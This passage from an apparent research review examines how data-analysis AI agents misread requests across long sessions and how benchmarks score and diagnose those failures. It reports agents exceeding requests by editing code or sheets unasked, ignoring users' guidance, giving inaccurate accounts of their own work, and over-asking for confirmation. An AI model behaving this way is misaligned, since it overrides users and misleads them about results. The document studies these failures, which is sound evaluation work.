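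The two explanations are compatible. A familiar phrase could determine which wrong analysis the agent starts, and pressure to finish could explain why it doesn't check the result against the request. But as with conditions that agents trade away, pressure to finish should cause errors mainly when the right analysis takes more work. A familiar phrase should also cause errors when the right analysis is just as easy, for example when the right column, "Net revenue", is beside one headed "Revenue".

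The published cases give mixed evidence on whether agents make these errors to finish with less work. AgentFuel's agents skipped the search for the incident, and agents in AlphaEval presented solutions to problems that had none, so both seem to have been trying to finish. But ranking intersections by deaths instead of by a rate saves only one division, so avoiding work is a poor explanation for that error.

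Giving models more time to think doesn't reliably help either. Li, Krishnan and Padman let four models think for between 256 and 16,384 tokens (word fragments) before answering the everyday questions. The amount of thinking made almost no difference, but the models acted on absent conditions far more often with thinking switched on than with it off. This doesn't rule out Posit's explanation, because thinking longer about a choice between two options differs from going back to question a suspicious figure. Haste also doesn't explain the colour-coding case, in which Opus 4.6 spent 17 steps inspecting the workbook and four analysing its colours before making changes nobody had asked for.

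## Losing track of the request over a long session

All the errors described so far can occur in response to a single message. But analysts rarely stop at one question. They narrow down a result, try another definition or return to an earlier version, and many of their requests make sense only in light of previous ones. An agent can therefore interpret the latest message correctly and still give a wrong answer, because it applies a condition the user has dropped or leaves out one that still holds.

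### What the agent has to carry from turn to turn

The agent must track the current filters, the definitions the user has given and the earlier results that later requests refer to. It must also know which of these the user has changed, and for how long. For example, "Count only online orders from now on" affects every later answer, while "What if we counted only online orders?" affects just one.

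Suppose the user in the sales example receives the four regional figures, then sends three more messages. The company sells online, to wholesalers and in its own shops. The table shows the correct answer to each message, in thousands of euros except in the last row.

| Message | Channel filter | North | South | East | West |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original request | None | 350 | 300 | 210 | 170 |
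| "From now on, count only online orders." | Added | 90 | 150 | 60 | 120 |
| "Use wholesale orders instead of online ones." | Replaced | 200 | 60 | 120 | 20 |
| "Drop the channel filter. What share of net revenue comes from each region?" | Withdrawn | 34.0% | 29.1% | 20.4% | 16.5% |

If the agent answers the last message with the wholesale filter still applied, it reports 50%, 15%, 30% and 5%. These shares make East look twice as important as South, although South brings in more. They still add up to 100%, and the user has no earlier shares to compare them with. Had the user asked for amounts again, the total of 400 would not have matched the 1,030 in the first answer.

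An agent can also forget instructions that still apply. In the last message, the user withdraws only the channel filter, so returns and internal orders should stay out. If the agent goes back to the raw data and includes them, it gets 35.0%, 25.8%, 23.3% and 15.8%, which are close enough to the right shares that few users would question them. A mistake on the third message is easier to notice. If the agent adds the wholesale filter without removing the online one, no orders pass both filters and the table is empty.

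The agent keeps this information in two places, the conversation and the code environment, where tables and variables usually persist from one message to the next. After the third message, a table called "orders" may contain only wholesale orders. If the agent computes the shares from that table, a reviewer needs the trace to tell whether the agent misread the last message or used the wrong table.

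### Sessions of 33 requests

In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 68 sessions of this kind, with 2,225 requests in total. They started from analyses published on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and kept 77 that ran properly and went deep enough. They turned three of these into sessions by hand and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, convert the rest in the same way. Every request came with reference code, a reference answer and a list of the earlier turns it depended on. Reviewers with graduate-level training checked these and made overly simple requests harder. The team dropped nine sessions it couldn't repair.

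The average session has 33 requests. A request depends directly on about three earlier turns, and the farthest is 11 turns back on average. Finally, the researchers deleted some reminders of earlier filters and definitions, then checked that each answer still followed from the session. The latest message therefore may not repeat everything the agent needs.

Each request is labelled by what it does to the analysis. An initial request sets up something new, such as a group of customers or a measure. An update permanently changes a definition or filter, as the second and third messages in the sales session do. A counterfactual changes a definition or filter for one answer only. A rollback returns to an earlier version, much as the last message in the sales session does. A request can have several labels.

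Each agent worked in a notebook that kept its variables throughout the session. An answer counted as correct only if every value the user had asked for was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The average gives each session equal weight.

| Model | Average | Initial | Update | Counterfactual | Rollback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5 | 52.4 | 41.1 | 36.7 | 33.0 |
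| GPT-5.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 35.0 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 21.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.7 | 43.0 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0 | 35.7 | 23.9 | 19.2 | 16.8 |

Every model did worst on rollbacks, where the user asks to go back to an earlier version. This may be partly because rollbacks can only happen once there are several versions, and accuracy fell as sessions went on. It dropped by almost 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a session. Accuracy was also lower when requests depended on more of the earlier turns or on turns further back.

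DeepSeek V4 Pro was also the judge, but it came last, so there is no sign that it favoured itself. In a check of 450 answers, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 93.1% of the time, and most of its mistakes were too lenient. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models in the table have successors, so today's agents may do better.

### Forgetting, using the wrong version and inheriting an error

Xu and colleagues also had Codex, running GPT-5.5, label 3,207 wrong answers from 33 of the sessions. Four of its categories are important here.

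| Error | What the agent does | Example from the sales session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | Ignores something the current message asks for | Gives amounts when the user asked for shares |
| Context memory | Forgets a rule from an earlier turn that the current message doesn't repeat | Counts returns again |
| State management | Uses the wrong saved table, result or version | Computes the shares from the wholesale table |
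| Cascade | Handles the current message correctly but builds on an earlier wrong result | Computes the shares from figures that have included internal orders since the first answer |

Context-memory, state-management and cascade errors together made up from 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6) of a model's wrong answers. Cascades were the largest category, and state-management errors were more common than context-memory errors. The remaining 31% to 48% included instruction-following errors as well as mistakes in coding, planning and statistical reasoning, so instruction-following errors accounted for less than half of every model's failures.

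The agents therefore seem to have lost rules from earlier turns less often than they picked the wrong version of a table or result. However, the boundary between these two errors isn't sharp, and some cases were hard to classify. Three people relabelled 200 of the cases without seeing Codex's labels and agreed with it on 81.5% of them (0.75 after correcting for chance).

Cascades are weak evidence of how well agents read requests, because the original mistake may have been a misreading or a bug, and a single mistake can spoil many later answers. If an agent had a 2% chance of making a new mistake at each turn, and any mistake made all later answers wrong, its accuracy would fall from 98% at the first turn to 51% at the thirty-third, even if it read the last message as well as the first. Real sessions are less strict, because not every request depends on every earlier one. Still, much of the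 47-point drop could come from accumulated errors rather than a decline in the agent's ability to follow the user.

Agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request in the late stages of a session than in the early ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents rely on saved results and check less, so early errors go uncorrected. Some of the decrease is probably harmless, since an agent that has already loaded and cleaned the data doesn't need to do it again. More steps didn't guarantee better results, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower.

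To test whether old tables and variables were the problem, the researchers cleared GPT-5.4's code environment once during each session but kept the conversation, so the agent had to rebuild its tables from what the user had said. Accuracy on the remaining requests rose slightly in sessions where it had been low or moderate and fell substantially where it had been high.

This fits the idea that some agents carry a corrupted table in their code while the conversation still contains the right instructions. However, the researchers sorted the sessions by their accuracy without the reset and measured the change from that same accuracy. Sessions where the agent was unlucky would tend to improve on any second run, and lucky ones would tend to get worse. A second run without a reset would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

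### Conversations in which the agent can ask

The requests in LongDS-Bench are fixed in advance, so they don't change in response to what the agent says. Other benchmarks have a language model play the user. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, ConDABench, which has 1,420 problems based on 338 published articles and notebooks. Many of the questions are incomplete. For example, a question about how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets doesn't define "low-budget".

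Articles rarely include the code behind their findings, so the researchers had to reconstruct it. One language model wrote code to answer each question, and another compared the result with the published answer and gave the first model hints until they matched. For the horror films, the code that reproduced the published figure set the limit at $1 million. Experts checked 275 of the problems and found that 92.7% of those needed no correction.

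During a test, GPT-4o plays the user. It is given the question, the data and the reconstructed code, but not the answer. It first classifies each message from the agent as an answer, a request for clarification or a request for confirmation. If the agent asks what "low-budget" means, the simulated user looks up the limit in the code and replies. If the agent picks a different limit without asking and presents a result, the simulated user doesn't object, and the conversation ends.

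OpenAI's o3 solved the most problems, 81.1%. It averaged only 1.08 exchanges with the user, so it almost always answered straight away. Dutta and colleagues found that newer models generally solved more problems in shorter conversations. They conclude that models are learning to do more with less interaction, but not necessarily getting better at long exchanges.

The scores on the harder problems are consistent with this. The researchers call a problem "deep" if reconstructing its code took at least three attempts, which was true of 103 problems. With the same software, o4-mini, released in April 2025, solved more problems overall than o1, released in December 2024 (72.5% against 69.4%), but fewer of the deep ones (42.7% against 50.5%). Because there are so few deep problems, each score on them has a standard error of about five points, so the gap between the two models could be due to chance.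 o3, released at the same time as o4-mini, beat o1 both overall and on the deep problems.

"Deep" also refers to how hard the analysis was to reconstruct, not to how long a conversation it needs. Most models averaged fewer than two exchanges, so the benchmark shows that they rarely hold long conversations, but not how well they handle them. Long conversations were often a sign of trouble. With one type of software, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 1.7 exchanges on problems it solved and almost ten on those it failed, because it kept asking for clarification or claiming that the data were incomplete, and didn't accept the user's replies.

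### Running ahead and asking permission

Earlier agents differed greatly in how closely they followed the user. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all since replaced, on 25 tasks from recent Kaggle notebooks. Most tasks required a prediction, such as whether it would rain the next day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played an analyst who knew the notebook author's main decisions and passed them on to the agent in up to 30 rounds. An agent succeeded if its predictions were at least as good as the notebook's.

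Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often went ahead with their own approach instead of following the user's guidance. In one session, the user recommended processing two sets of text features separately before combining them. Claude dismissed the recommendation and submitted results from a model it had already built. In another session, DeepSeek-R1 submitted a simple median as its prediction in the first round and kept using that method for the rest of the session, although the user later asked for much more.

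Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite, restating its plan and asking for approval before each step. It took as many as 30 rounds for routine data cleaning and failed some tasks because it ran out of rounds. It averaged 18.2 rounds per task, compared with 5.3 for Claude. Both succeeded on 40% of the tasks, as did o4-mini, so neither approach had a clear advantage.

Li and colleagues describe these differences as working styles, but Gemini's caution came partly from the instructions, which required every agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before any consequential action that changed the dataset. Gemini applied this rule to more steps than it needed to, whereas an agent that skipped such confirmations broke the rule. Different instructions might have made Gemini much quicker.

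### Changes that the user doesn't announce

In the sales session, the user states every change, but people also change their minds without saying so or explain the change badly. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, a benchmark for such cases. Its tasks involve online shopping and customer service for a retailer and an airline, so its scores don't carry over directly to data analysis.

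The researchers represent what a user wants as a set of conditions, such as a product's features and a maximum price. They then have a language model write a request that conveys these conditions badly, for example by leaving one out, giving a wrong value or describing one in a roundabout way. The benchmark has 11 such faults in four families, which concern the user's intention, assumptions, details and wording. Two other models must identify the same fault in the request. Software then runs both the true task and the one the request describes, to confirm that the fault has the expected effect. A missing condition should let more products qualify, for example, while roundabout wording should change nothing.

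During the conversation, what the user wants can change to a related set of conditions. This may happen when the user's patience drops below a certain level, or when the agent asks about something the user could reconsider. The user doesn't announce the change in full. Each question uses up some of the user's patience, and each rejected proposal uses up more. Once too little remains, the agent has to act on what it knows.

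The researchers compared an agent that never asked questions with ten methods for asking them, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with each. The best method depends on the type of task. For airline service, the method that did best across all tasks is not the one that did best on tasks after a change.

| Tasks | All tasks, no questions | All tasks, best method | After a change, no questions | After a change, best method |
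| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping | 52.5 | 58.0 | 45.9 | 53.3 |
| Retail service | 49.9 | 71.6 | 33.3 | 61.9 |
| Airline service | 46.6 | 59.5 | 28.7 | 40.8 |

Without asking questions, the agent scored 7 to 18 points lower after a change than it did overall. The user had never stated the new conditions, so the agent hadn't misread anything, and these cases are closer to underspecified requests. Asking questions is the obvious remedy, though it worked much better for retail service than for shopping.

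Zhang and colleagues also measured how often an agent failed because it was still pursuing the user's old goal. On the shopping tasks, this staleness rate was 9.7% for the agent that never asked questions and between 4.4% and 8.5% for the others. Most failures therefore had other causes. The method with the lowest staleness rate also completed the fewest tasks, so it evidently stopped pursuing the old goal without identifying the new one.

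To see whether such problems occur outside the laboratory, the researchers analysed 16,596 sessions from ten weeks of use of an unnamed commercial agent platform. Judge models compared the users' messages with the platform's descriptions of what they wanted. Among sessions on which both judges strictly agreed, 23.7% had a mismatch. The mismatches covered all four families of faults, and the sessions also contained every type of change in the benchmark. Sessions with a mismatch needed considerably more tool calls and got lower ratings than similar sessions without one.

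Unlike any simulation, these data show that the problem is common in real use. They don't show how often agents misread clear requests, because the 23.7% is the share of sessions in which the message and the user's aim diverged, whoever was at fault. That figure excludes sessions on which the judges disagreed, and the true rate among those could be higher or lower. The researchers can't release the sessions, and they don't report separate results for data analysis.

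### What simulated users distort

The four benchmarks make different assumptions about what users tell an agent and when they step in.

| Benchmark | What the user reveals | Does the user correct the agent? | Can the user's aim change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongDS-Bench | A fixed series of requests | No | Yes, and the requests state the changes |
| ConDABench | Details from the reference code, if the agent asks | No | No |
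| IDA-Bench | One instruction after another | Yes, if the agent contradicts the user's notes | The goal stays the same, but instructions accumulate |
| Drift-Bench++ | Some of the missing conditions, if the agent asks | Only by rejecting a proposal | Yes, mostly without an announcement |

A simulated user may be better informed than a real one. In ConDABench, the simulated user can always say exactly what "low-budget" means, because the limit is in the code. A real person who asks about low-budget films may have no limit in mind and reply "whatever is usual". The agent's questions would then be less useful than they are in the benchmark.

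ConDABench's simulated user is also more passive than most people. If an agent wrote "I counted films under $5 million as low-budget", many real users who had a lower figure in mind would object, and the agent could correct its answer. The simulated user accepts the result. Dutta and colleagues designed it this way so that an agent gets no credit for details it didn't ask about. But the benchmark may therefore underestimate agents that state their assumptions clearly and rely on the user to object.

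The lack of user reactions probably matters most in LongDS-Bench. A wrong answer draws no objection before the next request, so the error can spread through the rest of the session. A sales manager who knows that West brings in about a sixth of revenue would question a reported share of 5%. Real sessions with such users should have fewer errors that spread, though sessions with users who don't know what to expect could look much like the benchmark.

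The model that plays the user also affects the score. When Dutta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, as the simulated user and kept the same grader, the tested agent's score rose from 59.0% to 63.1%. They describe Qwen as slightly more lenient. The four-point difference is larger than the gap between many of the models in their ranking, so scores are comparable only when the simulated user is the same.

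Simulated users also make mistakes. Li and colleagues used another language model to check their simulated analyst's messages to Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the detailed instructions for each task. It found 20 departures from the instructions, some in the same message. In five, the analyst suggested a different type of model from the one specified, and in three it proposed removing data features that the task needed. An agent that follows such a suggestion diverges from the notebook whose result it has to match, so the benchmark can penalise it for doing what the user said.

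The researchers also tried a user who passed on precise instructions a few at a time. On 21 of the tasks, DeepSeek-V3 matched the notebook's result in about 40% of cases, compared with 24% on the full set with the vaguer user. Conversations grew from about nine rounds to almost 16, and a smaller share of them ended with a valid file. The same agent's score can therefore depend heavily on how precise the user is.

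Drift-Bench++ limits such slips by using software to control what the simulated user reveals and when the user's aim changes. A language model only puts this into words. Each user also has one of five decision-making styles, such as rational, avoidant or spontaneous. Judges who saw only the messages identified the styles far more often than chance. This shows that the simulated users are consistent and distinct from one another, but it is not evidence that real people with those styles would answer an agent's questions the same way.

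## How misreading is scored and told apart from other failures

To count misreadings, researchers have to decide which answers are wrong and then work out why. A scoring method can pass an agent that misread the request or fail one that read it correctly, and people who agree that an answer is wrong often disagree about the cause.

### Exact matching

The simplest scoring method compares the agent's answer with a stored correct one. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used it in *InfiAgent-DABench*, which they believed was the first benchmark of data-analysis agents. The benchmark has 257 public questions about 52 data files from GitHub. GPT-4 wrote the questions and then added instructions that should leave only one correct answer. Some instructions specify the method or the statistical settings. Others require each result to be written as a label followed by the value in square brackets, so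 that software can find the values and compare them with the answer key.

The researchers avoided a judge model because GPT-4 had agreed with human experts only 67% of the time when they tried using it to grade the open-ended questions. They did use OpenAI's data-analysis tool to produce the answer key. It answered each question three times, and they kept an answer only if all three matched. This removes random slips, but an agent can misread a question the same way three times, as some did in the AgentFuel tests. Human experts therefore also checked the material. They judged 93% of the stored answers correct, and the researchers dropped the 15% of samples that failed on any criterion.

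Suppose a benchmark built this way stores net revenue, in thousands of euros, as 300 for South and 350 for North. The table shows how exact matching would grade four answers.

| Question | Agent's answer | What happened | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South's net revenue without returns or internal orders | 300 | The agent left internal orders in, but South had none. | Pass |
| North's net revenue without returns or internal orders | 400 | The agent left internal orders in. | Fail |
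| North's net revenue without returns or internal orders | 350,000 | The agent gave the right amount in euros. | Fail |
| North's net revenue | 400 | The agent deducted only returns, which is a reasonable reading. | Fail |

The agent misread the request in the first two rows, but exact matching catches the error only where it changes the number. In the last two rows, exact matching rejects answers that many users would accept.

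The added instructions in InfiAgent-DABench should prevent the last two cases by specifying the unit and the definition. But people rarely write so precisely. Experts rated how tightly questions restricted the answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4's questions averaged 4.74, while human-written ones averaged 4.14. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can follow detailed instructions and shows little about how they interpret short ones. It also leaves out requests for charts, which software can't easily check against an answer key.

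Agents have since done very well on such questions. *DatawiseAgent* (2025) cites a reported score of 94.93% for an agent running on GPT-4o. GPT-4o is far weaker than Gemini 4 Argon, which passed only 38.3% of attempts under GDP.xlsx's strict rubrics. The spreadsheet tasks are harder in several ways, but a high score on fully specified questions doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle requests in ordinary office language.

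### Looser checks

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* scores answers more leniently in its Data Agent Benchmark, which has 104 questions that each require data from at least two databases. Agents reply in free text, and a script checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the reply. The scripts allow small differences in numbers and, where needed, in names.

A list answer passes if it includes every correct item, even if it also includes wrong ones, so the check requires full recall but doesn't measure precision. One question asks for the English-language books listed under "Literature & Fiction" whose ratings average exactly 5.0, and the answer key has 15. An agent that ignored the rating and listed every English-language book in the category would pass, because its list would include those 15. The researchers accept this because catching the extra items would take human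 reviewers or a judge model.

KramaBench grades the agent's code as well as its answer. Its answer score uses exact matching for text and some numbers, partial credit for approximate numbers, and F1 for lists. Its pipeline score is the share of essential steps, as listed by human annotators, that a judge model finds in the code. The two scores can rank agents differently. When Zhang and colleagues ran six agents on the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, their own agent OGDA had the best answer score, 73.0% against 62.2% for the runner-up, but came third on the pipeline score, with 49.8%. OGDA may have used valid methods that the annotators hadn't listed, or the judge model may have overlooked steps in its code. Some of the right answers may also have come from incomplete analyses.

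### Grading against an expert's method

Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, go further and compare the whole analysis with what an expert would have done. They work at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, and tested an agent that answers staff questions from the company's data warehouse. For each question, the expert responsible for that part of the business writes an "analytical contract" setting out what a good answer requires, and a second analyst reviews it. The contract can specify the tables to use or avoid, the dates and filters, the intermediate steps, the range the numbers should fall in, and claims the answer must not make.

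The test used 50 questions, ten from each of five business areas. Two configurations of the agent, called Fast and Reasoning, each answered every question three times, producing 300 traces. Only the ten finance questions had complete expert answers, because writing and reviewing each answer took a few hours.

One finance question was to compare first-quarter revenue with the same quarter a year earlier. In a typical run, the Reasoning configuration reported revenue within about 0.3% of the expert's figures, and its monthly trends were also close. But it used a different data table from the one the expert prescribed, skipped the required split of revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project, and didn't check the usual drivers of change. The table compares these requirements with the question as Kolli and colleagues describe it.

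| Requirement | Did the question state it? | Did the agent meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare first-quarter revenue across two years | Yes | Yes, within about 0.3% |
| Use the prescribed revenue table | No | No |
| Split revenue into projects and revenue per project | No | No |
| Check the usual drivers of change | No | No |

The agent met the one requirement the user stated, so it did not misread the request in the sense used here. The other three are conventions of the company's finance team. A member of that team would know them, and a manager might well expect them in the answer, but an agent can follow them only if someone has told it about them. Kolli and colleagues recommend adding a built-in guide to the company's definitions and preferred tables, along with checks that the agent follows it, but they didn't test an agent with such a guide. The judgement would be different if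 the user had asked why revenue had changed, because the answer would then need to include the split into projects and revenue per project.

These conventions still matter to the company because two tables that agree to within 0.3% this quarter may diverge in the next, and a user who sees only the answer would have no warning. The agent used a non-standard table in 15 of the 30 finance traces from the Reasoning configuration and skipped the required split in 27. It scored 83% for reporting a revenue change in the expected range, on the questions where that check applied. A grader who looked only at the numbers would therefore have passed most of the answers that the experts' criteria failed.

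The comparison between the two configurations is less informative because Fast refused to answer near the start of 73% of its runs and failed the study's test of whether a batch of runs is sound enough to score.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated runs can reveal uncertainty about a request even when no expert answer exists. Across three runs, the Reasoning configuration used different tables or changed its interpretation on 41 of the 50 questions. It kept the same interpretation but got different values on eight others, and was stable on only one. Kolli and colleagues treat the 41 as a minimum because three runs can miss some changes.

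Switching tables isn't always an error, because two tables may hold the same data. But if an agent takes "revenue" to mean gross revenue on Monday and net revenue on Tuesday, at least one of the answers is wrong for a user who meant the same thing both times. If the agent's interpretation of a vague question varies but becomes consistent once the user adds a definition, the request was probably underspecified.

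Stability doesn't show that the agent read the request correctly either, because an agent can repeat the same misreading in every run. Kolli and colleagues used another check that needs no expert answer, comparing each reply with the results of the agent's own queries, and found direct contradictions in 11 of the 150 Reasoning traces. This catches figures that the agent garbled or made up, but it also misses misreadings. An agent that queries and reports gross revenue passes even if the user meant a different measure.

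### When the grader is at fault

When an answer loses credit, researchers still have to find the cause, and sometimes the answer was fine. In their error analysis of OGDA, Zhang and colleagues gave one of seven labels to every question that received less than full credit. Five labels cover substantive errors: task misinterpretation, incorrect design of the analysis, incorrect inputs, errors in reading or cleaning the data, and failed execution. The other two cover right or nearly right answers that lost credit because of their format or scope, or a mistake in the evaluation.

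Their definition of task misinterpretation is close to the one used here. The agent answers a different question because it uses a population, subset, period, definition or target quantity that the question didn't intend. This category accounted for 32% of the KramaBench questions that lost credit, and all the substantive errors together accounted for 68%.

Results were very different on DiscoveryBench, where agents have to state a finding in words. Evaluation mistakes accounted for 40% of the questions that lost credit, and format or scope for another 29%. So the researchers considered the agent's finding right or nearly right in more than two thirds of these cases.

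The way DiscoveryBench grades findings helps explain this. A judge model splits the answer and the reference into separate findings and pairs those that apply to the same context, such as the same period or group. The score is

HMS = R × (1/n) × Σ v·r

Here R is the share of the reference's findings that the answer matched, and n is the number of findings in the answer. For each matched pair, v measures how well the variables agree, and r is 1 if the relationship is the same, 0.5 if it is similar but vaguer, and 0 if it is different.

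Suppose the reference is "In Q3, customers returned a larger share of sales in East than in South". An agent that reports exactly this scores 1. If it correctly adds that the share was larger in North than in West, n rises to 2 and the score falls to 0.5. If it writes "from July to September" instead of "Q3" and the judge model doesn't match the two, the score is 0.

These percentages are uncertain, partly because Zhang and colleagues were judging their own agent, and developers may be quicker than others to blame the evaluation. They guarded against this by requiring concrete evidence of an evaluation mistake and by labelling a failure as the agent's error whenever both kinds of error were present. But they don't report whether different people assigned the same labels, how many questions each percentage covers, or which of their three models produced the runs. If the KramaBench runs came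 from the best-scoring model, 32% could be as few as ten questions.

The 32% may also leave out some misreadings. If an agent misreads the scope of a question and reports a finding about a narrower group than the user asked about, the error could be counted as a format or scope problem instead.

### Wrong plan or wrong code

For the Data Agent Benchmark, researchers read 30 failed traces about book reviews and derived five failure modes from them. GPT-5 then used these modes to label 196 traces with wrong answers, at most one per question for each of three agents. It attributed 57% to incorrect implementation, 31% to incorrect plans, 11% to choosing the wrong data and 1% to giving up before making a plan. Runs that crashed or timed out were in a separate category.

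A plan counts as incorrect if it couldn't produce the right answer even with perfect code. The instructions to GPT-5 list three examples: leaving out an operation the user specified or implied, adding a condition the user didn't ask for, and stopping before meeting every requirement. All three could be misreadings, but the category also includes poor methods. In one trace, the agent had to find the decade whose books had the highest average rating. It averaged the ratings for each book and then averaged those averages, which gives a book with two reviews as much weight as one with 2,000. The agent interpreted the request correctly but chose an unsuitable way to calculate the answer.

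One of the researchers also labelled 30 traces by hand. The labels matched GPT-5's exactly in 20 cases, overlapped in three and disagreed in seven. With so few traces, the true rate of exact agreement could be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. If the researcher and GPT-5 had each assigned labels at random, in the proportions GPT-5 used overall, they would have agreed on 43% of the traces. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a score of about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is close to the 0.42 to 0.46 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

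*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* therefore uses the shares to rank failure modes, not as exact figures. Even the ranking is fragile, because GPT-5.4 put incorrect implementation only two percentage points ahead of incorrect plans.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Barke and colleagues ask where a run failed as well as why. They collected 170 failed traces from customer service, cloud-computing incidents, web research and other tasks. People marked every failure in a trace, then identified the critical one, the earliest from which the agent didn't recover. Under this rule, OGDA's mix-up of the age column and the wet-dry index wouldn't count as critical, because the agent corrected it in the next step.

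The critical failure gets one of nine labels:

- Failure to follow an instruction or the agreed plan
- Invention of information
- Invalid tool call
- Misinterpretation of a tool's output
- Misalignment between the user's intent and the plan
- Underspecified request
- Request that the available tools can't fulfil
- Block by a safety policy or access restriction
- System failure

Two of these categories cover misreadings. Misalignment between intent and plan means that the agent misunderstood the goal or a constraint and therefore made a wrong plan. Failure to follow an instruction or plan means that the plan was right but the agent departed from it. Human annotators judged misalignment to be the critical failure in 13 of the 170 traces (8%) and failure to follow in 41 (24%). They attributed another 21 to underspecified requests.

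Reading a trace took 20 to 24 minutes on average, so the researchers built a tool, AgentRx, to do it automatically. A language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy, based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the steps so far. Each constraint C has a guard, which determines whether it applies at step k, and an assertion, which determines whether that step satisfies it. The tool records every violation in a log:

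V = {(k, C, e) : the guard of C holds at step k, and step k violates C}

where e is the evidence. A judge model then reads the trace and the log and picks the critical step and its label. In the sales example, a guard could be "this step adds up net revenue" and the assertion "the data contain no internal orders". If the agent adds up revenue at step 6 with internal orders still in the data, the log records a violation at step 6. The judge may still decide that the critical failure was at step 3, where the plan left the exclusion out. If the model that writes the constraints also overlooks the exclusion, the log will contain no violation.

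With its best settings, AgentRx identified the exact step in 36% to 83% of traces and the right category in 46% to 66%, depending on the type of task. The 83% is for cloud-computing incidents, whose traces have a median of only three steps.

In the customer-service tasks, the judge recognised misalignment between intent and plan in 5.6% of its attempts when it had only a checklist of the categories. When it also had the violation log, it did so in 61.1%, though this is based on only six traces, each judged three times. It never correctly identified an underspecified request, with or without the log, even though this was the most common cause in these tasks. A count of misreadings from such a judge could therefore include cases in which the user had left something out.

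A judge reading the log can also mistake a later consequence for the original mistake. In one trace, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around the missing file. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety block at step 51, which was a late consequence of that belief. The same could happen with data-analysis traces. If an agent fails to apply a requested exclusion and later reports a contradictory total, the contradiction is easier to detect than the omission that caused it.

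### Users' corrections as evidence

The studies discussed so far depend on someone knowing the right answer. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, relied on users' reactions instead. They searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected a coding agent or objected to its work. GPT-5.4 extracted possible episodes, then checked whether quotations from the conversation supported each one and rejected almost half, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

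An episode could have several labels. The most common was violation of a stated constraint (38.3% of episodes), followed by misread intent (27.0%), inaccurate reports of the agent's own work (22.6%) and faulty implementation (17.8%). In 44.1% of the episodes with misread intent, the developer had left a significant gap in the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. If all episodes with such gaps are counted as underspecified requests instead, misread intent drops to about 15% of all episodes.

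The sessions also show that agents in real use make changes nobody asked for. In 10.2% of the episodes, the agent went beyond the request. In one recurring pattern, it took a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code. The agent that overwrites the Summary sheet in reply to a what-if question makes a similar mistake.

The method detects a problem only if the developer objects to it in the conversation. It misses cases where the developer quietly fixes or discards the code, or never notices the problem. Tang and colleagues point out that it misses some categories more often than others. A developer is likely to complain about a broken rule but may silently repair a small coding error. The sessions also come from developers who published their logs, so company projects and less enthusiastic users are underrepresented.

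Errors that users overlook are a bigger problem in data analysis than in coding. A developer can run the code and see that a button doesn't work, but a manager who asked for net revenue and received gross has no comparable test, so the conversation would contain no correction. If researchers applied the same method to data sessions, they would probably find many complaints about missing charts, wrong formats and unwanted edits, but few about wrong target quantities or dropped exclusions. The shares found in coding sessions therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for data work. The finding most likely to carry over is that users often have to repeat conditions they have already stated.

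### How reliable judge models are

Judge models are more reliable when they check a specific requirement than when they explain a failure. They agreed with people on 89.4% of individual constraints in ANCHOR and on 93.1% of answers in LongDS-Bench. In the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 matched the experts' final labels for a problem's form in 84% of cases and for its cause in 72%. The two experts also found causes difficult, initially agreeing on them in only 65% of cases.

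People can agree much more closely when they have clear rules. Three annotators using Barke and colleagues' categories on 30 traces reached an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.89. They had shared guidelines, and the researchers refined the definitions after reviewing disagreements. Vague categories may therefore explain part of the low agreement elsewhere.

A judge model can also contradict itself when it reads the same trace twice. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *TALK, EVALUATE, DIAGNOSE*, run the judge several times on each criterion, take the majority verdict as the score and separately record how much the verdicts vary. If z is the share of runs in which the judge considers a criterion met, the expected score for n criteria is the average of the z values, and its variance is

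Var = Σ z(1 − z) / n²

Suppose the judge checks an answer to the sales request five times against the request's four instructions. It finds three of them met in every run, but accepts "exclude internal orders" in only three of the five. The majority verdict gives the agent a perfect 4 out of 4, while the expected score is 0.9, with a variance of 0.24/16, or 0.015. A variance above zero is the researchers' signal to review the answer, and in this case the doubtful instruction is the most important one.

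Running the judge repeatedly doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. A judge given only the Summary sheet might accept the figures in all five runs, and the variance would then be zero.

### One failed run under different schemes

The question about books with a perfect rating shows how much a label depends on the scheme. In one failed run on the Data Agent Benchmark, none of the three tool calls that led to the final answer filtered for an average rating of 5.0. The researchers label this an incorrect plan with a missing operation.

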